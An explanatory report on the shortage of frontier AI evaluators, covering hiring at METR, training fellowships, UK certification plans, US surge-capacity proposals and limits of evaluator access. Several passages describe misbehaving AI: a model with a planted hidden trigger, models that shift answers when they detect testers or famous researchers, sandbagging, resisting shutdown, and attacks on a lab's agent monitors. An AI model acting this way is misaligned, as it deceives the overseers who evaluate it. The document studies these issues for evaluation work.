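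Part-time courses are easier to combine with a job. TARA teaches ARENA's curriculum on Saturdays, and its participants studied for about another three and a half hours during a normal week, according to TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*. On average, they estimated a 42% chance of finishing the same material alone. That is low for people motivated enough to give up their Saturdays, and it suggests that publishing a free curriculum isn't enough.

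Engineers can also contribute without joining a programme. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a free software library for building evaluations, and volunteers write tests for open collections that use it. This costs little, and employers can read the resulting code, much like the pull request in Jones's test. But without an intake or a final survey, it's hard to know how many volunteers later find evaluation jobs.

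### How METR hires

METR chooses its staff one by one and can't find enough of them, even though it can afford to pay well. It had only 35 people in August 2026, according to *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), in which the Chinese financial site 金融界 reports on a Business Insider article. METR was offering salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed and would ideally be many times larger, but there weren't enough people to hire. METR researcher Neev Parikh said the shortage limited how many questions the team could study, especially about how models reason internally.

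In spring 2024, METR offered research scientists between $158,000 and $365,000. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, an advert from early 2026, offered $250,000 to $450,000, with more for exceptional researchers. These are different posts, so the comparison is rough, but the highest advertised salary rose by more than a third in a little over two years and the shortage remained. A salary of $503,000 comes to about $250 an hour before benefits, which is within the range that consultancies charged for their paid trials, so METR could hire at least some consultants for the same money if it thought they could do the work.

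METR's posts are hard to fill partly because they require substantial experience of machine learning research. Xodarap (2024), in *METR is hiring ML Research Engineers and Scientists*, relayed METR's view that a shortage of people with this experience was its main bottleneck. METR was building tests of whether AI could do such research, and someone who has never done it would struggle to design a realistic task. Many good software engineers lack this experience, and those who have it can often get jobs at frontier labs.

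Applicants to METR may face a coding test, take-home tasks, technical and behavioural interviews, and a work trial of about two days at the office. METR promises to pay for the tasks and the trial, subject to visa rules (*Careers*). The trial is about as long as the one the consultancies took, but METR is judging a person it may employ for years and will have to supervise.

Evaluators disagree about how far METR has recruited from outside AI safety. In an online discussion, Barnes said only two or three of its current employees had worked full-time in technical safety before joining, and that she tried not to recruit people away from other good work. Another participant disputed this, saying he recognised about half the names on the staff list as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years, and named more than a dozen. Some of them had held research fellowships at safety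 institutes or made grants for safety projects.

Barnes replied that she had meant full-time technical jobs. One of the people he named had come straight from an undergraduate degree, and another had come partway through a doctorate in theoretical computer science. Several had worked in policy, grantmaking or operations. He still thought she had overstated her case, but agreed that METR hadn't noticeably reduced the supply of technical talent.

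METR has shown that someone can become a good evaluator without having held a technical safety job. But many of its recruits already knew the field and the people in it, so its record is weaker evidence of whether it could hire thirty engineers from banks and software companies who had never thought much about AI risk.

### Juniors, seniors and the pull of the labs

Critics argue that the training programmes produce junior people when employers want senior ones, and MATS's own interviews largely support this. Training also takes time from the people in shortest supply. MATS needs about 100 mentors for a cohort of about 120 fellows, and a senior evaluator who mentors a fellow has less time for evaluations that summer.

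The programmes reply that they take people who are nearly ready. According to yams and colleagues, the skills to contribute take years to develop, so a ten-week research phase works best for applicants who are already "90 percent of the way there". Fellowships also let a senior researcher watch someone work for months and then provide the personal recommendation that employers look for. When MATS asked alumni in a 2025 survey how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. This suggests that much of a fellowship's value comes from identifying good people and making them known to employers.

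If so, a shorter programme might work nearly as well. Some of the employers that MATS interviewed in 2025 suggested four-week work trials, which could screen four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Others wanted longer assessments, because three months often isn't enough to distinguish an independent researcher from one who works well under close supervision. The right length probably depends on the job. Four weeks should be enough to see whether an engineer can build sound tasks and run them reliably, but perhaps not whether they can lead an audit.

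Junior recruits also gain experience, and some go on to start organisations. About a tenth of MATS alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, took part in MATS and says in a testimonial published by the programme that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without it. Apollo is a good example of how a training programme can add to the supply of evaluators, but it took years, and the laws and pledges of 2026 allow much less time.

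The objection is weaker for experienced engineers. Someone who has spent ten years building machine learning systems at a bank is new to AI safety, but could spot the bad code that juniors let through. They would still need help choosing what to test. Employers say they want this kind of experience, but the programmes' selection rules tend to favour people with research backgrounds.

The labs may also hire the best graduates. MATS's headline figure doesn't show whether they do, because "AI safety or security" includes safety teams at the labs. Its alumni survey doesn't show this either. In the latest cohort, MATS recorded 94% of 18 respondents at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs, so the categories must overlap or contain errors. The survey was also voluntary, and MATS warns that it over-represents successful alumni. Few alumni seem to work on making models more capable. In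 an earlier survey, MATS found three from before the winter of 2023–24 who described their work that way, two of them in pretraining at Anthropic. But alumni who join Anthropic's safety team are also unavailable to outside evaluators.

Many mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Because a mentor's recommendation matters so much, some fellows are probably better known at a lab than at any evaluator by the time they finish. In the discussion about METR's staff, Barnes listed from memory 30 people at Anthropic who had already spent years on technical safety elsewhere, which is almost as many people as METR employs. She expected to be wrong about two or so. Nine of the 30 had come from universities or non-profits.

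The labs can also offer shares. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Business Insider that METR's salaries are similar to the labs' but come without equity. Newsroom America notes that Anthropic has recently gone public, which makes its shares easier to value and eventually to sell. This could also help METR, because an Anthropic employee who has sold enough shares can afford to leave.

Some people do leave the labs to work for evaluators. In September, Benton (2026) announced in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he would join METR. He argued that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. Painter expects more lab employees to follow if governments or the industry set clear rules for evaluation, and thinks the field could then grow very quickly. These recruits would have the research experience that METR finds hard to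 hire. But an evaluator that grew mainly by hiring from the labs would do little to reassure the White House officials who already consider existing evaluators too close to the labs.

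## The case for governments organising the supply

Some people think that neither consultancies nor charities will produce enough evaluators whom the public can trust, and that governments have to organise the supply. A lab that buys an audit may be unable to tell whether it is thorough, and may not mind if it is careless. An engineer at a bank cannot know which course or certificate would qualify them for the work. Few companies can afford to keep spare experts on the payroll in case of a national emergency. A government could define the job, certify the people who can do it, or hire them itself.

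Financial auditing is the usual model for government-organised AI auditing. Farley and Lansang (2025), in a Harvard law journal, draw on it to argue that governments should require AI audits by professional auditors, who would follow established standards under government oversight. The comparison is limited because accountants largely agree on what a company's accounts should contain, whereas AI evaluators are still working out how to tell whether a model is underperforming on purpose.

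### Britain's plan for a profession

According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), buyers of AI assurance can't easily judge what they are getting. Certificates in AI assurance exist, but their quality is hard to establish, and no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issues one. The government also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Assurance firms, especially small ones, struggle to attract and keep people with the right skills. Their clients often withhold the data and documents needed for a proper check, and investors have little incentive to fund new methods.

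The government considered three ways to raise quality. In the cyberattack evaluation described earlier, it could check the engineer who builds the simulated networks, the procedure for running a model on them, or the firm that employs the engineer.

Individual engineers can be checked through professional certification or registration. Certification develops a person's expertise in a subject, while registration tests their existing skills and experience against a standard, as in law or dentistry. The government gives the example of the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a common standard of competence for security workers and separate specialisms within it. An employer who can't judge a candidate's technical work could at least see that someone competent had judged it.

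Certifying evaluation methods, such as bias audits or performance tests, would make results from different firms easier to compare. But certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for computer security products, took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. An evaluation method that took that long to approve might be out of date before anyone could use it.

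Checking the firm means accrediting it. UKAS assesses whether an organisation is competent, impartial and consistent, and it has been running a pilot for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. This helps clients who want to know that an assessor keeps good records and handles conflicts of interest, but a firm could meet a management standard without employing anyone who can fine-tune a model.

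The government decided to start with people because it thought the market was too immature for the other two approaches to work well. It promised a consortium that would write a voluntary code of ethics, draw up a framework of skills and competencies, and identify the information that assurance providers need from their clients. A certificate or register would come later, probably beginning with auditors.

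The consortium took nine months to launch. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), published by the technology trade association techUK, announced in June that BCS, the professional body for IT, would chair it, with support from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). techUK leads the consortium's industry advisory group. The National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute are responsible for related work on measurement and innovation. BCS knows how to run a professional qualification, but it also has an interest in creating one. It had called for AI assurance professionals to be registered before the government published its plan.

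The consortium will spend its first year on the code, the framework and the information requirements, so a certificate is unlikely before the second half of 2027. That is too late for the White House accord's year-end deadline. It might be soon enough for Illinois, where the yearly audits begin in 2028, according to a *Chicago Tribune* column by James and Chase Malackowski. However, Illinois does not have to recognise a British qualification.

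The plan also includes an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to identify and reduce the risks of highly capable AI, with a first round due in spring 2026. The money is for methods and tools, so it would increase the number of evaluators only indirectly, for example if a university team used a grant to move into the field. It is a small sum for that purpose, about what Anthropic and Accenture expect to spend on their partnership every two weeks.

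### Counting Britain's assurance workers

It is unclear from official figures whether Britain already has plenty of people for this work. The UK government says that more than 524 companies operate in the country's AI assurance market, employing about 12,500 people, and that they added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. In the same document, the government also estimates that there are 161 UK-based assurance firms, but it does not explain the difference.

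The two figures probably reflect different definitions. The government counts a company's checks on its own AI as assurance, along with checks by outsiders, and describes independent providers as a relatively small part of the market. The 524 companies may therefore include some that develop or use AI and also do some assurance, while 161 may be closer to the number whose business is assurance. The 12,500 workers seem to belong with the larger count. £1.01 billion divided by 12,500 is about £81,000 per worker, which is plausible for professional services. If only 161 firms employed them, the average would be 78 workers each, which is high for a young industry full of small companies.

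Neither count shows how many of these people test models. The government doesn't divide the 12,500 by task, and techUK describes a group that includes auditors, evaluators, assurance firm staff and people responsible for AI policy at ordinary companies. Someone who reviews an insurer's AI purchases belongs in the total even if they have never trained a model.

If one in ten did technical work on models, and one in ten of those could evaluate a frontier model, that would leave 125 people. Both proportions are guesses, and the true number could be several times higher or lower. The large total is weak evidence that Britain has a reserve of frontier evaluators, but much stronger evidence that it has people who could review policies, records and risk assessments.

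### What a certificate could show

The government and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied the skills that AI auditors need. They found that every audit role requires knowledge of risks and how to reduce them, law and ethics, and the sector that uses the system. Governance auditors also need leadership skills and a grasp of strategy, while technical assessors need a deeper understanding of complex AI systems. Firms mostly train their own auditors, because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. Courses in cybersecurity, data science, internal audit and software engineering each teach some of what an auditor needs, but there is no clear route from them into the job.

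A skills framework could help an engineer at a bank see which skills they lack, but it could also require too much. The study concluded that auditors should be able to assess the wider effects of AI on society. That ability matters more for auditing a system that screens job applicants than for checking whether a model really broke into a simulated network. A single certificate covering everything would exclude good engineers, so the framework will be more useful if it describes separate roles.

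Accountants have reached a similar view. *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025), published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, reports on a panel at the institute's conference. Cari Miller, who founded the Center for Inclusive Change in the US, divided AI assurance into oversight, performance and design. Oversight means examining a company's policies and how it follows them. Performance means testing statistically whether a system is accurate and robust, which takes a data scientist. Design means tracing how data moves through the system and finding the gaps. Miller called assurance a "team sport", and the panel expected teams to include lawyers, statisticians, ethicists and industry specialists.

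Gareth James, a partner at EY, said that assurers should also have practical experience, which meant at least having used AI systems and been involved in building them. EY gives its staff this experience by trying AI tools on its own systems before offering them to clients. James's requirement is sensible for auditing a business application, but assembling a tool from an existing model is different from training a model.

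Miller is certified to implement and audit against ISO/IEC 42001. She said this shows clients that she understands conflicts of interest, can develop a targeted evaluation and knows which controls to test. All three would be valuable in an AAL-2 audit, but a client would still need other evidence that someone could get the best performance out of a model or recognise sandbagging.

A certificate's credibility also depends on what happens to holders who do bad work. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends that professional bodies test their members' competence regularly, publish a register, investigate complaints and remove members when necessary. Members would have to keep their skills up to date and, once insurers offer suitable policies, carry professional indemnity insurance. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, also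 asks funders to build up independent assurance in non-profits and other public-interest organisations.

Its most demanding suggestion is that assurers consider standard terms giving their professional body access to client information for oversight. Without this access, the body would find it hard to investigate a complaint about a careless evaluation, since the evidence would be in transcripts and logs that belong to the lab, and its register would mainly show that members had once passed an exam. But a lab that worries about one outside firm seeing its unreleased model may well object to a second organisation reading the files.

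### Whether certificates come too early

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* reports that NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the Illinois law, calling its audit requirement premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or authoritative safety standards. These groups represent technology companies and were lobbying against regulation, but their description of the field was fair.

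The UK government also thinks it "may be premature" to regulate the profession now, and warns that certifying processes could suggest "consensus where it does not exist". An official certificate might lead buyers to trust a method that researchers abandon a year later. It could also favour people who are good at compliance exams over those who find new ways a model can cheat.

Supporters of the Illinois law can reply that a profession rarely forms before anyone is required to use it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called the industry's argument weak. The first audits are due in 2028, so evaluators have more than a year to prepare, and the legal deadline gives them and their funders a reason to start. Waiting for settled methods could mean waiting indefinitely, because the models keep changing.

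A government can also write guidance before it licenses anyone. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the proposed VET AI Act, under which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop specifications, guidelines and recommendations for third-party evaluators. Guidance is easier to revise than licensing requirements, and engineers can learn from it without waiting for an exam.

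The objection is strongest against a compulsory certificate for technical evaluators. A law requiring one in 2026 might have disqualified METR's staff while admitting someone with a management qualification and no experience of training models. A voluntary certificate does less damage if it tests the wrong things. It also makes sense to begin with skills that change slowly, such as statistics, keeping evidence and handling conflicts of interest.

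For technical work, a practical exam would be more convincing than a written one. An examiner could give candidates a flawed evaluation, perhaps one in which the model found the answer in a leftover file, and see whether they noticed the flaw. The certificate could expire after a year or two, which fits Partnership on AI's advice to reassess people regularly. The exam would resemble the work trials that METR already uses, except that many employers could accept the same result. Somebody would have to keep writing new flawed evaluations, and the best people to do that are senior evaluators, who are already in short supply.

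### Experts for a crisis

A certificate helps people enter the field over several years, but a government facing an AI emergency might need experts within days. In November 2025 the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) proposed ways for the US government to build surge capacity, a supply of outside experts it can call in quickly.

In one of its scenarios, an AI system that protects the electricity grid stops reporting a familiar kind of intrusion just as a hostile country invades a US ally. Investigators suspect that the attacker has planted a hidden trigger in the model. Operators could leave the system running and perhaps help the attacker, or switch it off and lose their main defence. Experts would search the model for the trigger, check whether other systems have the same problem and design a way for people to take back control.

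LawAI sorts the people needed for such emergencies into eight groups:

- researchers who study how to understand and control AI systems
- model evaluators and red teamers
- specialists in how several AI agents interact
- engineers who monitor, fine-tune or shut down running models
- people who defend models against poisoned data and other attacks
- people who secure the applications built on models
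- investigators who trace contaminated data
- specialists in safety standards and risk governance

An appendix adds a ninth group, security engineers who protect data centres and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Frontier evaluation draws mainly on the first two groups, though an AAL-2 audit would also use the security engineers.

LawAI interviewed people inside and outside government and judged that the overwhelming majority of these experts work outside it. The private sector employs the most, including at frontier labs, large technology companies and start-ups. Federal teams were small and had trouble recruiting and keeping staff; CAISI had slightly more than 20 people. Nobody has a complete list of the experts inside or outside government, and LawAI calls its map of those outside a best guess. It also considered only US citizens, because most others can't get a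 security clearance. That excludes many candidates, since non-citizens earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates that US universities awarded in 2022.

Each way of bringing outsiders into government has a legal obstacle.

| Route | Whom it could bring in | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres, whose employers can keep paying them | Excludes for-profit companies and independent researchers unless Congress changes the law |
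| Expert or consultant appointment | People from any employer | They can't do work that the agency's regular staff already do, or cover staff shortages |
| Schedule A appointment for a critical hiring need | People from any employer | Lasts at most 60 days in any 12 months; the government must pay the salary |
| Contract agreed before a crisis | Employees of the contractor, called in when needed | Contractors can't take decisions reserved for officials, and the agency needs its own experts to check their work |
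| Other transaction agreement | Companies, universities and non-profits, alone or in groups | Only some agencies can use it, mostly for research and prototypes |
| New hiring authority for AI security | People from any sector | Congress must pass it; the federal personnel office could create a version, but with little control over pay |
| National AI Reserve Corps | Experts from all sectors, vetted and trained in advance | Needs new authority and funding; members could plan to serve no more than 130 days a year |

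The rule on experts and consultants could be especially awkward for CAISI. Its regular staff evaluate models, so an outsider appointed to help them might be doing prohibited work. An agency with no evaluators would be freer to appoint one, but would have nobody on staff who could judge the results.

Almost every hiring route is slow. Even the faster kinds of federal hiring routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence often takes a year or more. Agencies often reject applicants who used illegal drugs in the previous year, including marijuana that was legal in their state. LawAI's main remedy is to hire and clear people before a crisis, then leave them in their normal jobs until the government calls them up.

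The reserve corps would do this on the largest scale. Its members would train together, perhaps twice a year, and have pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. LawAI compares several bodies that could run it, including the White House, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and NIST. The choice could affect recruitment, because several researchers at frontier labs said they would be less willing to join a programme run by Homeland Security, given its bureaucracy and the work it does.

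Engineers from outside the frontier labs are less likely to have financial conflicts of interest. Federal employees can't take part in matters that would directly affect their own finances, and lab employees often hold shares in their company. LawAI suggests giving reservists a status with somewhat looser ethics rules, but this prohibition would still apply. An engineer from a bank might have no such conflict, but a consultant from Accenture might, because the rule also covers an outside employer's finances and Accenture has a large contract with Anthropic.

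A reserve would make existing experts available faster but wouldn't create new ones. LawAI names METR as a possible source of people, yet calling up five of them would take a seventh of METR's 35 staff, probably just when people wanted its opinion of the model involved. An employer that lends staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act can also end the arrangement at any time. The plan would add more to the country's capacity if it recruited engineers who don't already evaluate models and used the training exercises to teach them how.

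A 130-day limit is long enough for many AAL-1 audits, so reservists could in principle help with routine evaluations too. However, LawAI designed its proposal for emergencies. Conflicts of interest would be a greater concern in routine evaluations if an evaluator then returned to a company with a stake in the result.

### Government institutes as employers

A government that wants regular evaluations could instead employ the evaluators permanently. They would not depend on a lab for their income, and could work with classified information, for example when testing whether a model helps with nuclear weapons. A government also needs some experts of its own to supervise outside evaluators. Federal rules on contractors require agencies to know enough to question the work they buy.

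The UK AI Security Institute has recruited both from the labs and from outside them. Its staff have included a research director from Google DeepMind and former participants in the ARENA course. But the institute concentrates on the security risks of advanced AI and, as the UK government points out, doesn't cover assurance for all the companies that build and use AI. This is one reason for creating a wider profession.

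CAISI, part of NIST, has a harder recruiting task. In late 2025 its staff included specialists in machine learning, cybersecurity and biosecurity, who also worked on agent security, hidden triggers and ways around a model's safeguards. The standard federal pay scale then topped out at about $163,000 before local supplements, while METR's advert a few months later started at $250,000. LawAI adds that federal hiring teams are often understaffed and may not know enough about AI to judge candidates. Their usual filters favour advanced degrees and long CVs, so they could overlook a self-taught researcher with excellent work.

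Federal jobs have also been less secure than they once seemed. The Department of Homeland Security hired roughly 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, and a number of them resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offer to leave. A government-wide hiring freeze followed in 2025, with exceptions for national security and public safety. An engineer with a steady job at a bank might reasonably hesitate to leave it for a unit that the next administration could close.

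The government may find more people among its own contractors and laboratories. One of LawAI's interviewees said the Department of Energy's National Laboratories have more AI expertise than most people realise. MITRE, RAND and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, all federally funded research centres, also work on AI and employ many people who already have security clearances. LawAI thinks these centres are probably the easiest outside source to use in the near term, but too small to meet the need alone. Most of these people have not evaluated frontier models, so CAISI would have reason to give them a work trial too.

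A draft bill from June 2026 by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would give CAISI $100 million a year. If CAISI spent a quarter of that on staff, at $250,000 each including overheads, it could employ 100 people, about five times as many as in late 2025. The Cato Institute explains that CAISI would run its own evaluations of models' abilities, security flaws and safety claims. It would also oversee private auditors, and the Office of Congresswoman Trahan (2026) says that every large frontier developer would have to retain at least one CAISI-licensed verification organisation. LawAI notes that the bill would move CAISI out of NIST and give it an "expanded, quasi-regulatory role".

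If CAISI held both roles, it could occasionally test the same model as a private auditor to see whether the auditor had missed something, which is a better check on competence than an exam. But it would also compete with those auditors for staff. The FRONTIER Act followed in July as a separate bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

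Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer have planned for the government to carry out some audits itself until private capacity grows. This would let an audit law take effect before a private auditing profession exists. On 19 November, they and Representative Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), quotes Maloy as saying that the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes". It doesn't specify who these outsiders would be or mention a temporary government role. The sponsors are still asking experts for advice on the text.

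A temporary public service would need most of its people at the start, when they are scarcest. If all of CAISI's staff in late 2025 had been testers, they would have made about five teams of four, too few to assign one to each of the six companies in the White House accord. The government would also have to avoid hiring the evaluators whom private organisations need in order to grow. It could instead recruit engineers new to the field on fixed terms of two or three years, pair them with experienced evaluators, and let them move to private auditors afterwards. That would be slower than hiring from METR, but it would leave the country with more evaluators.

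## The case that methods and access are scarcer than people

Consulting contracts, fellowships and government jobs would put more engineers to work on evaluations. Some researchers doubt that this alone would produce sound audits, because engineers can only run tests that somebody has devised, on models that a lab lets them examine. If a test doesn't measure what it should, ten engineers will get the same misleading answer as two, with a smaller margin of error. Adding engineers also won't let a team look inside a model if the lab allows only a week of ordinary queries.

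The problem is more serious for some questions than for others. In the cyberattack evaluation, a script can check whether the model reached a hidden file. Nobody has an equivalent check for whether a model would resist its developers' attempts to shut it down. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) similarly argues that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities, since a model that completes a task is clearly able to do it. It adds that risks from people misusing a model may be easier to evaluate than risks from a model that pursues the wrong goals, which "may prove intractable". Even abilities are becoming harder to test, as Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 for those that matter for AI research.

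### Cotra's argument against verifying too early

After Amodei and others called for a slowdown in September, many people proposed that outside evaluators verify the labs' commitments. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, replied that this does things in the wrong order. She works at METR but was giving her own views.

Cotra's argument starts with companies' claims about losing control of AI, which she thinks are too vague to confirm or disprove. An auditor can verify a specific claim such as "We ran this test on this model before release", but not "Our models are unlikely to escape human control", because it leaves open which models, over what period and with what safeguards. She also thinks no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

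There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, so more precise wording would not solve the problem. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught their models only to do well on those benchmarks. An upper limit on the risk is also hard to estimate even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly accelerate its own development. An auditor could therefore confirm every score a company reports and still not know whether its models are safe.

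Cotra expects the industry to need technical standards that apply to every company, including those in other countries. But people can't write good standards until they agree on how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well that works. She would therefore have outsiders concentrate on producing evidence as scientists do, by forming hypotheses about a risk, finding ways to test them and publishing as much of the data as possible. Labs could then copy each other's safety methods, scientists outside the industry could join the debate, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the company. METR tried to work this way in its Hugging Face investigation, though it described its methods without publishing its prompts or code.

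This argument is strong for loss of control but weaker for much of what the new laws require. The Illinois audits will check whether companies did what they promised. One of Brundage and colleagues' example findings for AAL-2 is that a company followed its release procedure for a particular model. An auditor can establish that from records and interviews without knowing how to measure a model's goals.

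### Models that respond to who is asking

Even a carefully designed test can mislead if the model reacts to the person running it. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this in *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the non-profit AI lab Transluce in August 2026. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which can put the user's email address into the text the model reads, and added a short memory file with the user's name and job.

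The team prepared 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the American public. The team then asked the model the same questions under each identity, about 100 per task, none of them about the user. In one task, for example, the model had to say whether it would give a food voucher to a starving person who was not on the approved list, and how confident it was that it would act that way. In the others, it estimated its chances of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to borderline harmful requests.

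On average, the effects were small. With well-known AI people, the model's confidence that it would act as it had said was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users. Its estimated chance of solving a problem fell by 1.5 points, and its grades fell by 0.11 on a ten-point scale. These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, and they were much larger for a few people. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, confidence fell by 5 points, and the model was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. For the linguist Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points.

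The team also compared 24 models from six families, and 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to an ordinary user. The drop was statistically significant for 16. Some older models often mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning. The latest Claude and GPT models did so less than 3% of the time, but their behaviour still changed, so an auditor relying on transcripts would probably miss the effect.

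A test with invented names may not show how a model responds to real, important people, and a famous red teamer may get more or less help than a stranger would. An unknown engineer from a bank might have a slight advantage, because the model's answers shifted less for invented AI employees than for famous ones. But the engineer would have to hide the nature of the work. When the team described an invented user as someone who tests Claude for misbehaviour, its answers shifted about as much as they did for famous researchers, and sometimes more.

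The experiment is weaker evidence against tests with objective answers, because most of its tasks asked for self-assessments or judgements. In small pilots, the team found no clear effect on more factual tasks, such as deciding whether a transcript showed cheating. A shift of one or two points is unlikely to change whether a model can break into a simulated network, but it could matter more in a test of honesty or caution. Better methods can also help, as three of the four detailed marking guides the team tried removed the gap in grades.

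Evaluation results can also depend on how questions are worded. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether 17 text models and 6 speech models would disclose that they were AI. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in their answers, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. A large team that wrote thousands of similar questions could get a precise result and still learn little about how models behave in ordinary conversations.

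Researchers disagree about the remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to observe models when the models don't detect that they're being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the experiment, objects that sampling everyday conversations doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both spoke to Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. An outsider would also need the lab's permission to read most everyday conversations, because they are in the lab's logs.

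### What each kind of access allows

At the end of 2025, most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three deeper kinds. With black-box access before release, evaluators can query a model and read its answers. With grey-box access they can also see some of its internal workings, and with white-box access they can see all of them and fine-tune the model. Documents and interviews provide evidence about the company that testing a model cannot.

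| Access | What an outsider can establish | What the outsider can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | What the model does for ordinary users | Abilities that safety filters hide; any danger before release |
| Black-box, with filters off | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need more sophisticated elicitation |
| Grey-box | More precise scores; some signs of sandbagging | Problems in models or systems outside the sample |
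| White-box | Abilities that appear only after fine-tuning; internal signs of deception | Weaknesses that nobody yet knows how to look for |
| Documents | Whether the company's evidence supports its conclusions | Whether staff follow the policies; anything the company left out |
| Staff interviews | How people make decisions in practice | Deliberate concealment, unless records expose it |

Time also limits what evaluators can learn. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A week is enough to run existing tests but hardly enough to design new ones, debug them and repeat the surprising results. Access can also be limited after an incident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) warns that outside investigators who see only a model's inputs and outputs have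 to reason from indirect evidence, so their conclusions deserve less confidence.

Good access, by contrast, can make a very small team productive. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October it reported a similar result at OpenAI, where one person from METR and one from Redwood Research had also worked for three weeks. A larger team without access to those systems could not have done the same tests.

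Outsiders can also find gaps in a company's reasoning by reviewing documents, without running new tests. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with access to some unpublished material and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This doesn't mean the risk was high.

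In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck, who works at Redwood Research, distinguishes evidence analysis from generating facts, for example by testing a model. He thinks the two may require very different skills. He also suspects that when the risks are greatest, outsiders should generate only a small share of the relevant facts, with companies reporting the rest. If he is right, evaluators need fewer engineers to run tests than the laws seem to imply, and more people who can judge a technical argument.

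Chiodo told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily", and that giving them a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing. An employee can explain which documents influenced a decision, or why a team dropped a test. Auditors would still need records to check these accounts, since an employee may be mistaken or protective of the company. After the Hugging Face incident, METR asked for staff interviews, complete transcripts and the ability to run every model involved, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains.

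Labs have reasons to limit access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and supervising visitors takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that secure interfaces, confidentiality agreements and a dedicated contact person could address most of these concerns. The funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, warned that capability evaluations were not on track to fill the role people expected of them, partly because evaluators lacked access.

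Evaluators who have access still need methods for interpreting what they find. METR had employee-like access for its October study of Anthropic, but much of the confidential evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers could not judge for themselves, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

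### Shared testing tools

If good methods are scarce, evaluators could get more from each one by sharing it. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) proposes that CAISI publish a set of standard evaluations alongside the government's classified ones. Jake Taylor, who established CAISI and now runs Axiomatic AI, would start with biodefence, child safety and ways to trace AI-generated material. He compares current evaluation to testing a computer chip only at the end of the production line. Chipmakers also measure at every step, so they know which step failed while they can still correct it.

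Taylor proposes using government purchasing to spread the tools. To sell an AI system to a federal agency, a company would have to show which properties it had checked, by what method and with how much uncertainty. The US government built a market for reliable encryption products this way, with a testing programme that has run since 1995.

Standard tools could let fewer experts do more. If one team publishes thirty simulated networks, other teams don't have to build their own, and less experienced engineers can run the published ones by following instructions. Brundage and colleagues expect automation and reusable infrastructure to make audits cheaper, although evaluators may spend the savings on more computing. Taylor wants engineers embedded with the labs to build the tools, which he does not present as a replacement for staff. He regrets that the original federal team had neither the money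 nor the access to embed engineers.

A good method can save a lot of labour. Taylor points out that when an OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics, anyone could download the machine-checkable proofs and verify them in minutes. No comparable program exists for checking whether a model is honest, so standard tools would save the most labour on questions that evaluators already know how to answer.

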